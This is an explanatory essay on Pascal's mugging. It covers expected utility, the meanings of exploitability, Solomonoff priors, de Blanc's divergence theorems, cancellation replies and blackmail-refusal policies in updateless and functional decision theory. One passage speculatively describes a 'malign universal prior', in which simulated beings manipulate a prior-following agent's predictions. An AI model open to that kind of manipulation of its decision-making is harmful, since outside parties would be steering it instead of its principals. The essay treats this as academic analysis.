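# Pascal's mugging and exploitability: can a decision theory protect itself by penalising exploitable policies?

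## The mugging, and three meanings of "exploitable"

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcomes. A stranger promises or threatens something enormous and asks for a small sum of money. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But the stakes are so large that, even multiplied by the tiny probability that he is honest, they outweigh the money, so the victim should pay under a standard rule of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky described and named the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of eternal life makes belief in God the better bet.

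Most people would confidently refuse to pay the mugger, but it is harder to say what is wrong with the reasoning for paying. One diagnosis is that anyone who knows the argument can take money from an agent who accepts it. If that is the fault, a good decision procedure should include an exploitability penalty, a term or rule that counts a policy's openness to exploitation against it. Whether such a penalty could work depends on what "exploitation" means, and writers on the mugging use the word in at least three ways.

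### Expected utility, acts and policies

The rule that leads to trouble is "maximise expected utility". A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the value of each of its possible outcomes multiplied by its probability, and summed:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, u(x) is the utility of an outcome and the p's are the probabilities. Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a fair coin that wins the agent 6 dollars on heads and costs him 4 on tails. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the bet is worth half of 6 minus half of 4, which is 1. Declining is worth 0, so he bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality,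 which concerns how to choose means to given ends.

An act is one choice on one occasion, while a policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation of a given kind. Handing over five dollars tonight is an act, and "hand five dollars to anyone who makes a claim this large" is a policy. The act costs five dollars, but the cost of the policy depends on how many strangers make such a claim.

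The mugging also needs utility to be unbounded, meaning that the measure of value has no upper or lower limit. This is a weaker assumption than the infinite utility that Pascal's wager assigns to eternal life, because every outcome can have a finite value even if the values rise without limit. Expected utility can still be infinite when every outcome has a finite value, as in the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli introduced in 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2^n units of utility if that happens on toss n. Each possible length of game adds 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4, then ⅛ × 8), so the sum has no limit. The mugger needs only one finite prize, provided he can choose its size.

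### A threat and an offer

Yudkowsky's stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The Matrix, from the film of that name, stands for the idea that our world is a computer simulation.

The number in the threat is written with four arrows in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, where each additional arrow means repeating the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is already a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall, each the exponent of the one beneath it. The known universe has only about 10^80 atoms, too few to write that number out in ordinary digits.

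Yudkowsky picked such a number because it is enormous yet easy to specify. The Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives each computable hypothesis a probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. Involving vast quantities does not in itself lower a hypothesis's probability, and a very short program can compute 3^^^^3. He grants that the stranger's story is far more complicated than it sounds, since a full statement of it would have to describe an outer universe, its computer and the stranger's line of communication to it. But even if the story's probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. A person would laugh the stranger off, but Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that really did assess such probabilities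 and act on the products.

He would not have paid either, and thought it more likely that he had misunderstood rationality than that rationality required paying. But he had no principle behind his refusal, so he considered several possibilities. He asked, "Do I have an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments 'anyone could make'?" He also wondered whether he objected to any plan whose most likely outcome is a loss, and whether he simply ignored very small probabilities. None of these answers satisfied him, and he asked his readers for a solution.

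Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story as a dialogue and changes the threat into an offer. The mugger threatens to shoot Pascal unless he hands over his wallet, then finds that he has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to bring back double the wallet's value tomorrow, or ten times its value, if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance of his keeping such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal objects that the man is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

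The mugger then offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal accepts that his utility is unbounded, that it counts happy days, and that 2,000 such days are worth exactly twice as much as 1,000. The mugger claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can deliver any finite amount of utility by magic. Pascal's credence (his degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that the mugger has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, so an offer of 10 quadrillion happy days would be exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet. When he wonders aloud whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger truthfully replies that nothing in the bargain is infinite.

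The two stories are interchangeable in a single expected utility calculation, but they differ in what happens when someone refuses. Bostrom's mugger leaves that person as they were, while Yudkowsky's, if he is honest, makes the world catastrophically worse. The difference matters when evaluating policies, because a threatener who wants money has little reason to approach someone with a firm reputation for refusing threats, so refusal may prevent the threat from arising. Someone with a reputation for refusing offers gets no such benefit, and loses any honest offers they might have received.

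### Why the mugger can always raise the stakes

Write c for the cost of paying, V for the value the mugger claims is at stake and p for the credence that payment will make the difference he says it will. Paying has the higher expected utility whenever

p × V > c

Strictly, p is the probability of the deaths if the victim refuses minus their probability if he pays. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely, since a being this strange might just as well kill people because somebody paid. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The threat drops out of the calculation only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake even the slightest difference matters. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) defends a reply like the first reader's.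 On this view, the victim may discount the mugger's reward if there are many equally large, unmentioned rewards that he might receive by choosing otherwise.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with smaller numbers than Yudkowsky's. Suppose that 5,000 dollars given to a good cause would save one life, so five dollars are worth 0.001 lives. The mugger claims that 10^50 lives are at stake, and his victim has a credence of 10^-20 in that claim. The expected value of paying is 10^-20 × 10^50, or 10^30 lives, compared with the 0.001 lives that the five dollars are worth. At that credence, any claim above 10^17 lives would have been enough to favour paying.

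The natural reply is the one Pascal made about the livres, that bigger claims deserve less belief. This is correct, but to justify refusing the claim of 10^50 lives, the victim's credence must be below 10^-53. If he announces that it is 10^-60, the mugger can raise the claim to 10^60 lives, and paying again gives up a thousandth of a life for an expected gain of one life. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal compares this to a contest to name the higher number, which the person who speaks second always wins, so he declines to state any odds until he has heard the promise.

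Going second protects the agent only if its credence falls at least as fast as the claim grows. Gwern considers three cases. If credence falls more slowly than the claim grows, the product p × V rises without limit, and a large enough claim will get the agent to pay. If credence falls in exact proportion, the product stays constant, and an agent who has reason to refuse a small claim has the same reason to refuse every larger one. If credence falls faster, large claims are worth less than small ones. Gwern prefers exact proportion because, with a steeper fall, an agent might refuse one demand for 20 dollars yet accept 2,000 separate demands for a penny, each with a correspondingly smaller reward, although the totals are the same.

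Hiller and Hasan work through a function with the required shape. Their Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

For one day this is about one in a billion. For any number of days, the expected return is less than a millionth of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger then claims that for any promise of x days, 2^x of his colleagues are silently promising Pascal the same. Pascal had reduced the probability of a promise of x days by a factor of 2^x, and the colleagues cancel that reduction exactly. His expected gain, summed over every promise the mugger might make, now has no limit. Pascal can repair this by adopting a steeper function, but when the mugger asks why, he admits that his only reason is his wish to keep the wallet. That seems to me the right point for the mugger to press, because knowing which credences would make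 refusal safe is no evidence that those credences are correct.

A ceiling on utility would stop the mugger too. If nothing could matter as much as 10^17 lives, the victim with a credence of 10^-20 could refuse the mugger whatever the claim. Gwern objects that nobody knows where to put the ceiling, and that an agent who reached it would have no reason to do anything further. An exploitability penalty is attractive because an agent could adopt it without bounding its utility.

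### Sure loss, predictable loss and the best opponent

In the strictest sense, an agent is exploitable if it is open to a sure loss, meaning that some set of trades, each acceptable to the agent, would leave it worse off whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book when the trades are bets, and a money pump when they are exchanges of goods. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. He values a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry at 60 cents too. If he buys both at those prices, he spends 1.20 dollars and collects one dollar whatever the weather. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a professor who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him 20 dollars for each swap, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, so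 the professor ends up with his original contract and 60 dollars poorer.

The mugging is often mistakenly called a Dutch book as well. Gwern, for example, writes that it seems to be "a money pump or a Dutch Book", which the mugger can repeat until his victim is broke. The running example shows why it is not one. The figures below are in lives, measured against never having met the mugger.

| | Mugger lying | Mugger honest |
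|---|---|---|
| Threat, victim pays | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Threat, victim refuses | 0 | −10^50 |
| Offer, victim pays | −0.001 | +10^50, less 0.001 |
| Offer, victim refuses | 0 | 0 |

If the mugger is honest, paying is better than refusing by about 10^50 lives, whether he has made a threat or an offer. The row for paying a threat shows a sure loss of 0.001 lives only relative to a world in which the mugger never turned up, and the victim cannot choose that world. In Gustafsson's definition, the victim of a money pump pays for something he could have kept for free, but the victim of an honest threatener cannot keep the 10^50 lives without paying.

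More generally, a trade that loses in every possible case has negative expected utility, whatever the probabilities, because every term in the sum is negative. The victim pays because the expected utility of paying is positive, so the payment cannot be a sure loss. Repeating the trade does not change this. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's betting odds obey the axioms of probability, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). Infinite sets of bets raise further problems, though Gustafsson argues that agents who maximise expected utility and use foresight can avoid exploitation even then.

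The mugger's victim does suffer a predictable loss, meaning a loss to others that is nearly, but not completely, certain on his own probabilities. In the running example, he thinks there is one chance in 10^20 that his five dollars will buy anything. If he pays a million muggers, he loses five million dollars, and the chance that at least one of them was honest is at most 10^-14. The LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) makes the same point with a credence of 10^-21 and one such deal every second for 60 years. After some 1.9 billion deals, the probability that none has succeeded is 0.999999999998. This undermines a familiar defence of expected utility, that gains and losses average out over many trials, because no human life contains nearly enough trials.

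The near-certainty of losing does not by itself make paying the mugger irrational. A householder who buys fire insurance will very probably never get his premiums back, but few people would say that the insurer has exploited him. The mugger also knows whether he is lying, and the victim does not. Gustafsson requires the victim of a money pump to know the whole set-up in advance, because being exploited by someone who knows more "need not be a sign of irrationality". If predictable loss is to count against a policy of paying, some further reason is needed. The obvious candidate is that the mugger, unlike the insurer, can invent a payoff large enough, given the victim's credence, to make paying seem worthwhile.

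In game theory, a policy's exploitability is how much worse it does when it faces the best possible opponent. This measure ignores how likely the agent is to meet such an opponent, whereas whether a loss is predictable depends on the agent's own probabilities. The measure also assumes that there is an opponent. The inequality p × V > c does not require one, because an agent can consider a hypothesis about 10^50 lives without anyone having threatened it.

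## 2007 to 2009: the same problem without a mugger

A payoff hypothesis is a claim that some act would bring about a particular gain or loss, which may be enormous. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger states one, but an agent can also read one in a book, make one up, or already have one because its method of assigning probabilities covers every such claim. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that "you can pascal-mug yourself, without anyone showing up to assert or demand anything". You only have to wonder whether the lives of 3^^^^3 people depend on what you do next.

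Most people would soon drop the thought, but Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that could not. He assumed its probabilities would come from something like the Solomonoff prior, which makes such payoff hypotheses unavoidable.

### How the Solomonoff prior weighs a hypothesis

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it has any evidence. Ray Solomonoff published his prior in 1964, in a theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence from the items so far.

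Programs in a language that can express any computation can be written as strings of 0s and 1s. Each program that prints a sequence represents the hypothesis that the agent will observe that sequence. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^-n, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin n times. After each observation, the agent eliminates every program that printed something different and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. The probability that the next item will be a 1 is then the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 next. For an agent that acts as well as observes, a hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns what the agent will observe.

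This favours patterns. A million 1s in a row have a very short program, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. The length of the shortest program for something is its Kolmogorov complexity. For any two programming languages, this length differs by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one to the other.

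A program of 200 bits has a weight of 2^-200, or about 6 × 10^-61. A hypothesis of that length with a payoff of 10^50 lives, as in the running example, is worth about 6 × 10^-11 lives, and the victim would rightly prefer the 0.001 lives that his five dollars can save. But suppose that replacing 10^50 with 10^99 lengthens the program by ten bits, which is a generous allowance. The weight falls by a factor of 1,024, the payoff rises by a factor of 10^49, and the hypothesis is now worth about 6 × 10^35 lives. The same 200 bits would be enough to compute 3^^^^3, and a fifth arrow would add a few bits at most.

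The stranger's full story would take far more than 200 bits, but the extra length doesn't grow with the number of lives. Once a program describes a world where lives depend on the agent's choice, a version with vastly more lives is only slightly longer.

The problem arises because the prior depends on the length of a program but not on the time and memory needed to run it, and simulating 3^^^^3 people would take a great deal of both. Yudkowsky considered a penalty for large computations, which he called "a hack that solves the problem", but he doubted that hypotheses that require them are less likely to be true. An agent with such a penalty might conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

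An agent with the Solomonoff prior therefore gives the mugger's hypothesis some weight before he speaks, and his words are evidence that raises or lowers that weight. The agent also gives weight to hypotheses in which the same lives depend on whether it blinks, or on which shoe it puts on first.

### De Blanc's two theorems

Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem with Peter de Blanc and two others in the summer of 2006. Two months after Yudkowsky's post, de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that the problem is worse than a single bad decision, because the sum that defines expected utility for an agent of this kind does not converge.

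His agent faces an unknown environment, which he models as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent puts in a number (its act) and gets a number back (the outcome). It has tried a finite set of inputs and knows what came back. The expected utility of an untried input k is

EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

where the sum runs over every hypothesis f about the environment, p(f) is the probability of f, and U(f(k)) is the utility of what f returns for k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

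- The hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far.
- Each of these has a positive probability, and some computable function of a program's number in a list of all programs gives a positive lower limit for it. The probabilities themselves need not be computable, and in the Solomonoff prior they aren't.
- Utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

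Under these assumptions, the sum diverges for every untried input. A bounded utility function always gives a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof depends on a function B that exceeds every computable function infinitely many times. If all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, B(x) is the largest output that any program up to number x gives for the input k, leaving out programs that never finish. Suppose some computable function F were greater than B everywhere. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows a program to use its own number, so some program, number m, outputs F(m). But B(m) must be at least as large as the output of program m, which contradicts the supposition. If B exceeded F only finitely many times, adding a large enough constant to F would produce a computable function greater than B everywhere,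 which has just been ruled out. B is closely related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

De Blanc then converts programs into payoff hypotheses. For each program, he constructs a hypothesis that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and returns, for any new input, an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output for k. Because the conversion is mechanical, a computable function can bound how improbable these hypotheses get along the list, but none can bound their payoffs, which grow as fast as B. The payoff therefore exceeds 1 divided by the probability infinitely often. Each time it does, the product of payoff and probability is at least 1, so the sum of these products cannot converge.

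A steeper prior, like the steeper function with which Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tried to protect himself, wouldn't solve the problem, because the theorem holds for any computable rate at which the prior falls with program length. Even if an n-bit program had a weight proportional to 1/3^^^n, the payoffs would still grow faster than the probabilities shrank. The theorem doesn't apply to a prior that lowers a hypothesis's probability according to its payoff, because a computable lower limit on such probabilities would amount to a computable upper limit on the payoffs.

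The 2007 agent makes a single choice. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that alternates between acting and perceiving forever, and so must evaluate policies. Utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions. The assumption about utility becomes that a program can examine the start of a sequence and certify a lower bound on its utility, and that these lower bounds can be arbitrarily large. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

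The environments in this proof give the agent a fixed series of perceptions whatever it does, so every policy does equally well in them. Ignoring them and comparing two policies only in the environments where they fare differently doesn't avoid the problem, because the construction also works when the payoff depends on what the agent does. For example, an environment could provide a vast payoff if the agent's next action is 1 and an ordinary life if it is 0. The sum of the differences between the policies then doesn't converge either.

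### What an undefined expectation means for choice

If every policy has infinite expected utility, they all tie. Undefined expected utility is worse, because the total depends on the order in which the agent adds the terms. Suppose that an agent's hypotheses contribute an endless supply of expected gains and losses of one life each. If the agent alternates between them, starting with a gain, its running total moves between one and zero forever. If it adds two gains for every loss, the total rises without limit, and the reverse ratio makes it fall without limit. The agent could always start with the shortest program and work up, but that order depends on the programming language.

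A real computer would stop after finitely many hypotheses and get a finite total, but its decision would depend on where it stopped. However large a lead one act had over another at that point, some single hypothesis further down the list would be enough to erase it.

This is a different failure from paying the mugger. The victim in the running example calculates that handing over five dollars has the higher expected utility, but de Blanc writes that his agent would "have no way to choose between policies using expected utility". Nobody profits from this, so it is hard to see what an exploitability penalty would penalise.

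De Blanc lists four assumptions one might give up. He thinks the most questionable is that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family and friends instead of about them. Bostrom's Pascal fits this assumption fairly well because he wants happy days for himself, but Yudkowsky's victim does not, because he would never perceive the 3^^^^3 people outside the Matrix. If utility depends on more than perceptions, whether the sum converges depends on the utility function, and de Blanc thinks it might be possible to extend his argument to some such functions.

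Another way out is an uncomputable utility function. If the utility of a sequence of perceptions equals its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded and yet every policy has a finite expected utility. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* had similarly proposed that utility should grow no faster than the complexity of the scenario. Tying utility to complexity seems a poor account of what matters. A typical 90-digit number takes about 300 bits to specify, so if the badness of a massacre equalled the complexity of its death toll, a typical 90-digit death toll would be worse than 3^^^^3 deaths, because 3^^^^3 has a shorter description.

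An agent could also assign zero probability to some computable environments from the start. But no evidence could then raise those probabilities, so the agent would have to be certain in advance that it is not in any of those environments. The remaining option, and in de Blanc's view perhaps the simplest, is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges but has other drawbacks.

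### Do opposite hypotheses cancel?

Many of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had overlooked something simpler. One noted that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might, for all he knew, cause a near-infinity of death and suffering in the world that runs our simulation. He typed them anyway, because he had no more reason to expect harm than good. Another added that, as far as anyone knows, the Solomonoff prior gives exactly the same probability to the hypothesis that typing the letters destroys the universe as to the hypothesis that it saves the universe. On this view the two payoffs cancel, and hypotheses that nobody has proposed can be ignored. The second reader didn't extend the argument to the mugger, because he counted the mugger's threat as slight evidence that made the two probabilities unequal.

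Cancellation is a familiar answer to Pascal's original wager. For every god who rewards belief there might be one who rewards disbelief, and since the rewards are all infinite, they are easy to treat as equal. With finite payoffs, the probabilities have to match much more closely for the two to cancel.

In the running example, a 10^-20 probability of saving 10^50 lives is worth 10^30 expected lives. Suppose that an opposite hypothesis, on which the same act costs 10^50 lives, has a probability that differs by only one part in a billion. After the two cancel, 10^21 expected lives remain, which is more than enough to determine what anyone should type. The probabilities would have to agree to within one part in 10^33 to bring the remainder below the 0.001 lives that five dollars can save.

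An imbalance of one part in a billion is also probably too small. Under the Solomonoff prior, two hypotheses have either equal weights or weights that differ by a factor of at least two. If "typing this saves everyone" takes one bit more to write than "typing this kills everyone", half of the 10^30 lives does not cancel. Some programming languages might give the two hypotheses equal lengths, but to cancel fully they must also fit the agent's lifetime of evidence equally well. One commenter suggested that even the idea of QWERTYUIOP is evidence, because the operator of the simulation might have put it into the reader's head.

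A reply in the thread pointed out that an imbalance in favour of refusing the mugger is no better than one in favour of paying. The agent would keep its five dollars because of a tiny asymmetry between two far-fetched stories, and similar asymmetries would determine everything else it did.

This shows that an agent which calculates the probabilities of opposite hypotheses is not justified in assuming that they are equal, though it doesn't show that they must differ. Even if the hypotheses paired perfectly, de Blanc's sums would not converge, because the terms would still be as large. An agent could get zero by adding the terms in matched pairs, but it would have chosen that order because it gives zero.

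### "Many muggers"

The most careful version of the cancellation reply is Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" argument. In it, a stranger joins Pascal and the mugger and suggests that if Pascal declines, one of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for declining. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal has agreed not to assign zero probability to anything possible, and he can't see why this reward is less likely than the one the mugger offers.

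Hiller and Hasan trace the mistake to salience. They call a possibility salient when it has entered the agent's calculation, either individually or as a member of a series to which the agent has assigned probabilities. The mugger's offer brings remote rewards for paying into the calculation but leaves out the remote rewards for refusing. Pascal may discount a newly salient possibility only if it is cancelled by a symmetrical possibility that was not previously salient. If the mugger introduces a series of possibilities, another series must match it one to one, with the same probabilities and rewards.

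For Hiller and Hasan, a small probability alone is not enough reason to ignore a possibility. Their Pascal won't ignore the slight chance that his car's emissions make the world worse, because they are more likely to do harm than good. He also steps back from the mugger, who might knock him out at any of countless instants in the next few seconds. The probability for each instant is minute, but stepping back lowers all of them, and nothing offsets that benefit. He can, however, ignore the chance that his wallet grows wings and flies into the mugger's sink. The wallet would have less far to fly if the mugger took it home, but some equally absurd event is just as likely if Pascal keeps it.

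The matching has an advantage that Hiller and Hasan don't mention. If paying and refusing offer the same remote rewards with the same probabilities, Pascal can ignore those rewards without adding them up, so it doesn't matter whether the sums converge.

The mugger can answer that he has given his word and the imaginary benefactors haven't. Hiller and Hasan use Bayes' theorem to reply that hearing the demand should make Pascal less confident that the mugger has powers from another dimension, because a being with such powers would have little need for his wallet, while an ordinary swindler would want it. This seems right, but it doesn't lower Pascal's credence enough to justify refusing. Suppose he began with a credence of 10^-20 and that a being with real powers is a thousand times less likely than a swindler to ask for wallets. His credence falls to about 10^-23, so a payoff of 10^50 lives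 still has an expected value of 10^27 lives. The case for refusing therefore depends on the claim that the rewards for refusing are at least as probable as the reward the mugger promises. If they are more probable, Pascal has an overwhelming reason to refuse, but it comes from benefactors he knows nothing about.

The argument relies on Pascal's ignorance to match the two sets of possibilities. The stranger concedes that some of the possibilities may be more likely "in some objective sense", but says that Pascal has no reason to give a higher total value to either set. If Pascal did have such a reason, the stranger adds, then maybe he should accept the offer. Whether this is good enough depends on what a credence is. A person who never had exact probabilities for such things can reasonably treat two possibilities alike when nothing favours either. An agent that calculates its weights from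 the lengths of programs isn't ignorant in this way, because it has a number for each possibility and the two numbers may differ.

Hiller and Hasan mean their argument to cover hypotheses that no one has put forward. Their mugger tells the reader to imagine that he is secretly the next person the reader will meet, with an unspoken offer. The stranger answers that nobody needs to hand over a wallet for that reason, since going about one's ordinary business is just as likely to bring bliss. For human readers, this is if anything easier to accept than the reply to the mugger, because there is no testimony to explain away.

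It doesn't carry over to the agent de Blanc studied, which has assigned a probability to every computable hypothesis. By Hiller and Hasan's definition, all of those hypotheses are salient, so there are no overlooked possibilities left to restore the balance. The balance then depends on whether the weights the agent has already assigned are symmetrical, which was the point in dispute over QWERTYUIOP.

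### Payoff hypotheses with evidence behind them

Symmetry is also hard to claim when there is evidence about which outcome an act makes more likely. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger relies on research rather than magic powers. He cites work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and on how much humanity might achieve if it survives. The number of possible future people is vast, and everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting whether they live. Hiller and Hasan describe the argument as implying that someone who maximises expected utility ought to devote every decision, however small, to humanity's long-term wellbeing. Balfour's mugger suggests that this would be a reason to abandon expected utility theory.

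Suppose the future could hold 10^30 lives and that some act raises the chance of reaching that future by one part in 10^25. The act is then worth 100,000 expected lives. The victim could learn this from research, without having to trust a mugger. A reputation for ignoring muggers would not help him, because the future lives are at stake whether or not anyone mentions them.

Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion, but they acknowledge that their argument answers him only where the tiny risks to future people really are symmetrical with possibilities that nobody had considered. They believe that at least some of these risks are, but they don't explain why. Symmetry is plausible for the choice of which shoe to put on first, which might save humanity or doom it through some untraceable chain of events. It is much less plausible for spending on asteroid tracking, which could backfire but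 is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, just as Pascal's emissions are more likely to do harm than good. By Hiller and Hasan's own reasoning about the car, the small chance that this spending prevents a catastrophe can't be ignored.

Another case, usually called the malign universal prior, has a possible exploiter even though nobody speaks to the agent. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so a short program can describe a simple universe and run it long enough for intelligent life to evolve there. The inhabitants might work out that agents elsewhere make decisions with this prior. They could then make an easily specified part of their universe reproduce such an agent's observations, so that their universe becomes one of its surviving hypotheses, and change the predictions when the agent's choice matters to them. The program for their universe could be shorter than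 the one that correctly describes the agent's surroundings, and would then have more weight. This is speculative and assumes an agent that follows the prior exactly. The agent would reach the hypothesis through its own reasoning, but the beings it describes would still want something from the agent. If they could foresee that the agent would disregard such predictions, they would have no reason to make them.

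## Early replies: refusing to pay as a policy, as one refuses blackmail

People have little reason to try to manipulate an agent they know will ignore them, and some of Yudkowsky's first readers thought this reasoning also solved the problem of the mugger. In October 2007, soon after *Pascal's Mugging* appeared, one of them commented that a policy of heeding such threats would encourage more of them. The commenter at first doubted that this could outweigh 3^^^^3 deaths, but thought it might if encouraging threats also made it harder to respond to a genuine one on that scale.

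Later in the thread, another reader suggested that the agent should calculate the expected utility of following a rule, not of making a single payment. A rule that left the agent "utterly vulnerable" to anyone who merely claimed enormous powers might have terrible consequences, because strangers could order the agent to do enormous harm. The reader added that if paying still had the higher expected utility under this approach, vulnerability might be "genuinely the correct outcome", however absurd it seemed.

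The argument later became more precise on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the post. A well-designed agent refuses blackmail as a matter of policy, whatever the threat. The mugger is a blackmailer with an unusually large threat, so the agent refuses him under the same policy, without estimating how likely he is to be honest.

### Why blackmailers avoid people who refuse

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a blackmailer who has found out about her target's indiscretion. If the target refuses to pay and exposes her, his secret comes out too, and both suffer. The game tree below uses made-up numbers for the outcomes, with the blackmailer's result first.

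- She says nothing: 0, 0
- She threatens him, and then
  - he pays: +10, −10
  - he refuses: −5, −100

Once the blackmailer has made her threat, her target loses 10 if he pays and 100 if he refuses. If she expects him to pay, she threatens him and gains 10. If she expects him to refuse, she makes no threat, because she would lose 5 by making it, and he loses nothing. A target who would refuse therefore ends up better off than one who would pay, although refusing is the worse choice for anyone who actually receives a threat.

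The blackmailer may misjudge people. Suppose she threatens everyone who would pay, and mistakenly threatens a refuser with probability e. A target whose policy is to pay then loses 10, and one whose policy is to refuse loses 100 × e on average. Refusing is the better policy if e is less than one in ten.

A policy of refusing to pay deters threats only if the threatener can foresee it, at least roughly. A blackmailer who picks names from a telephone directory will threaten refusers and payers alike. The threatener must also be acting for gain, since someone who enjoys hurting people won't mind that a refuser never pays.

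The argument's third requirement is that blackmailers leave refusers alone, and even a greedy one with perfect foresight might not. She might adopt her own policy of threatening everybody and always carrying out the threat, hoping that her targets will give way first. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a similar case from bargaining, in which two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or get nothing. An agent that would find any share below 80 dollars unbearable can expect the other to accept 20. If both agents are like this, neither gets anything.

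### Refusing without a prior promise

A target could protect himself by signing a contract that would bankrupt him if he ever paid a blackmailer, provided he showed it to her before she made her threat. Most people have no such contract when the threat arrives. Causal decision theory tells an agent to weigh what might happen if it chose each option now by how probable each outcome is. The blackmailer has already made her threat, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays, and a blackmailer who knows this will threaten it.

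Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches a different answer because the agent compares whole policies, using the probabilities it had before it made any observations. It then does whatever the best policy prescribes for its situation. In the example, if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in a hundred, the policy of refusing loses 1 on average and the policy of paying loses 10, so the agent refuses when a threat arrives. It doesn't recalculate on the assumption that it is one of the unlucky refusers, so it needs no contract to hold it to its policy.

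Dai had described part of this idea in the *Pascal's Mugging* thread. He suggested that someone choosing between A and B should ask which option they would prefer everyone with the same perceptions and memories to choose, across the multiverse. They should resist asking which universe they are probably in.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call their version functional decision theory. As Schwarz explains it, the agent asks what would happen if the theory recommended refusing in this kind of situation, rather than what would happen if the agent refused. The blackmailer predicts the agent's choice by working out what the theory recommends. If it recommended refusing, she would probably have foreseen this and made no threat, but if it recommended paying, she would have made one. The agent prefers not to be threatened, so it refuses.

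Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms. One is that the theory depends on the agent supposing something mathematically false. The agent has to suppose in turn that the theory recommends paying and that it recommends refusing, but what the theory recommends in a given situation is a mathematical fact, so one of these suppositions must be false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and they present this as the main open problem for their theory. Schwarz wonders why the agent can't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses, which could at least be true.

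Schwarz's best-known objection is a case in which refusing looks absurd. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for one dollar. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but she occasionally threatens someone who would refuse. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't build a useful reputation. Functional decision theory tells him to refuse and be ruined, because someone who refuses would probably not have been threatened. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding the threat is no longer an option.

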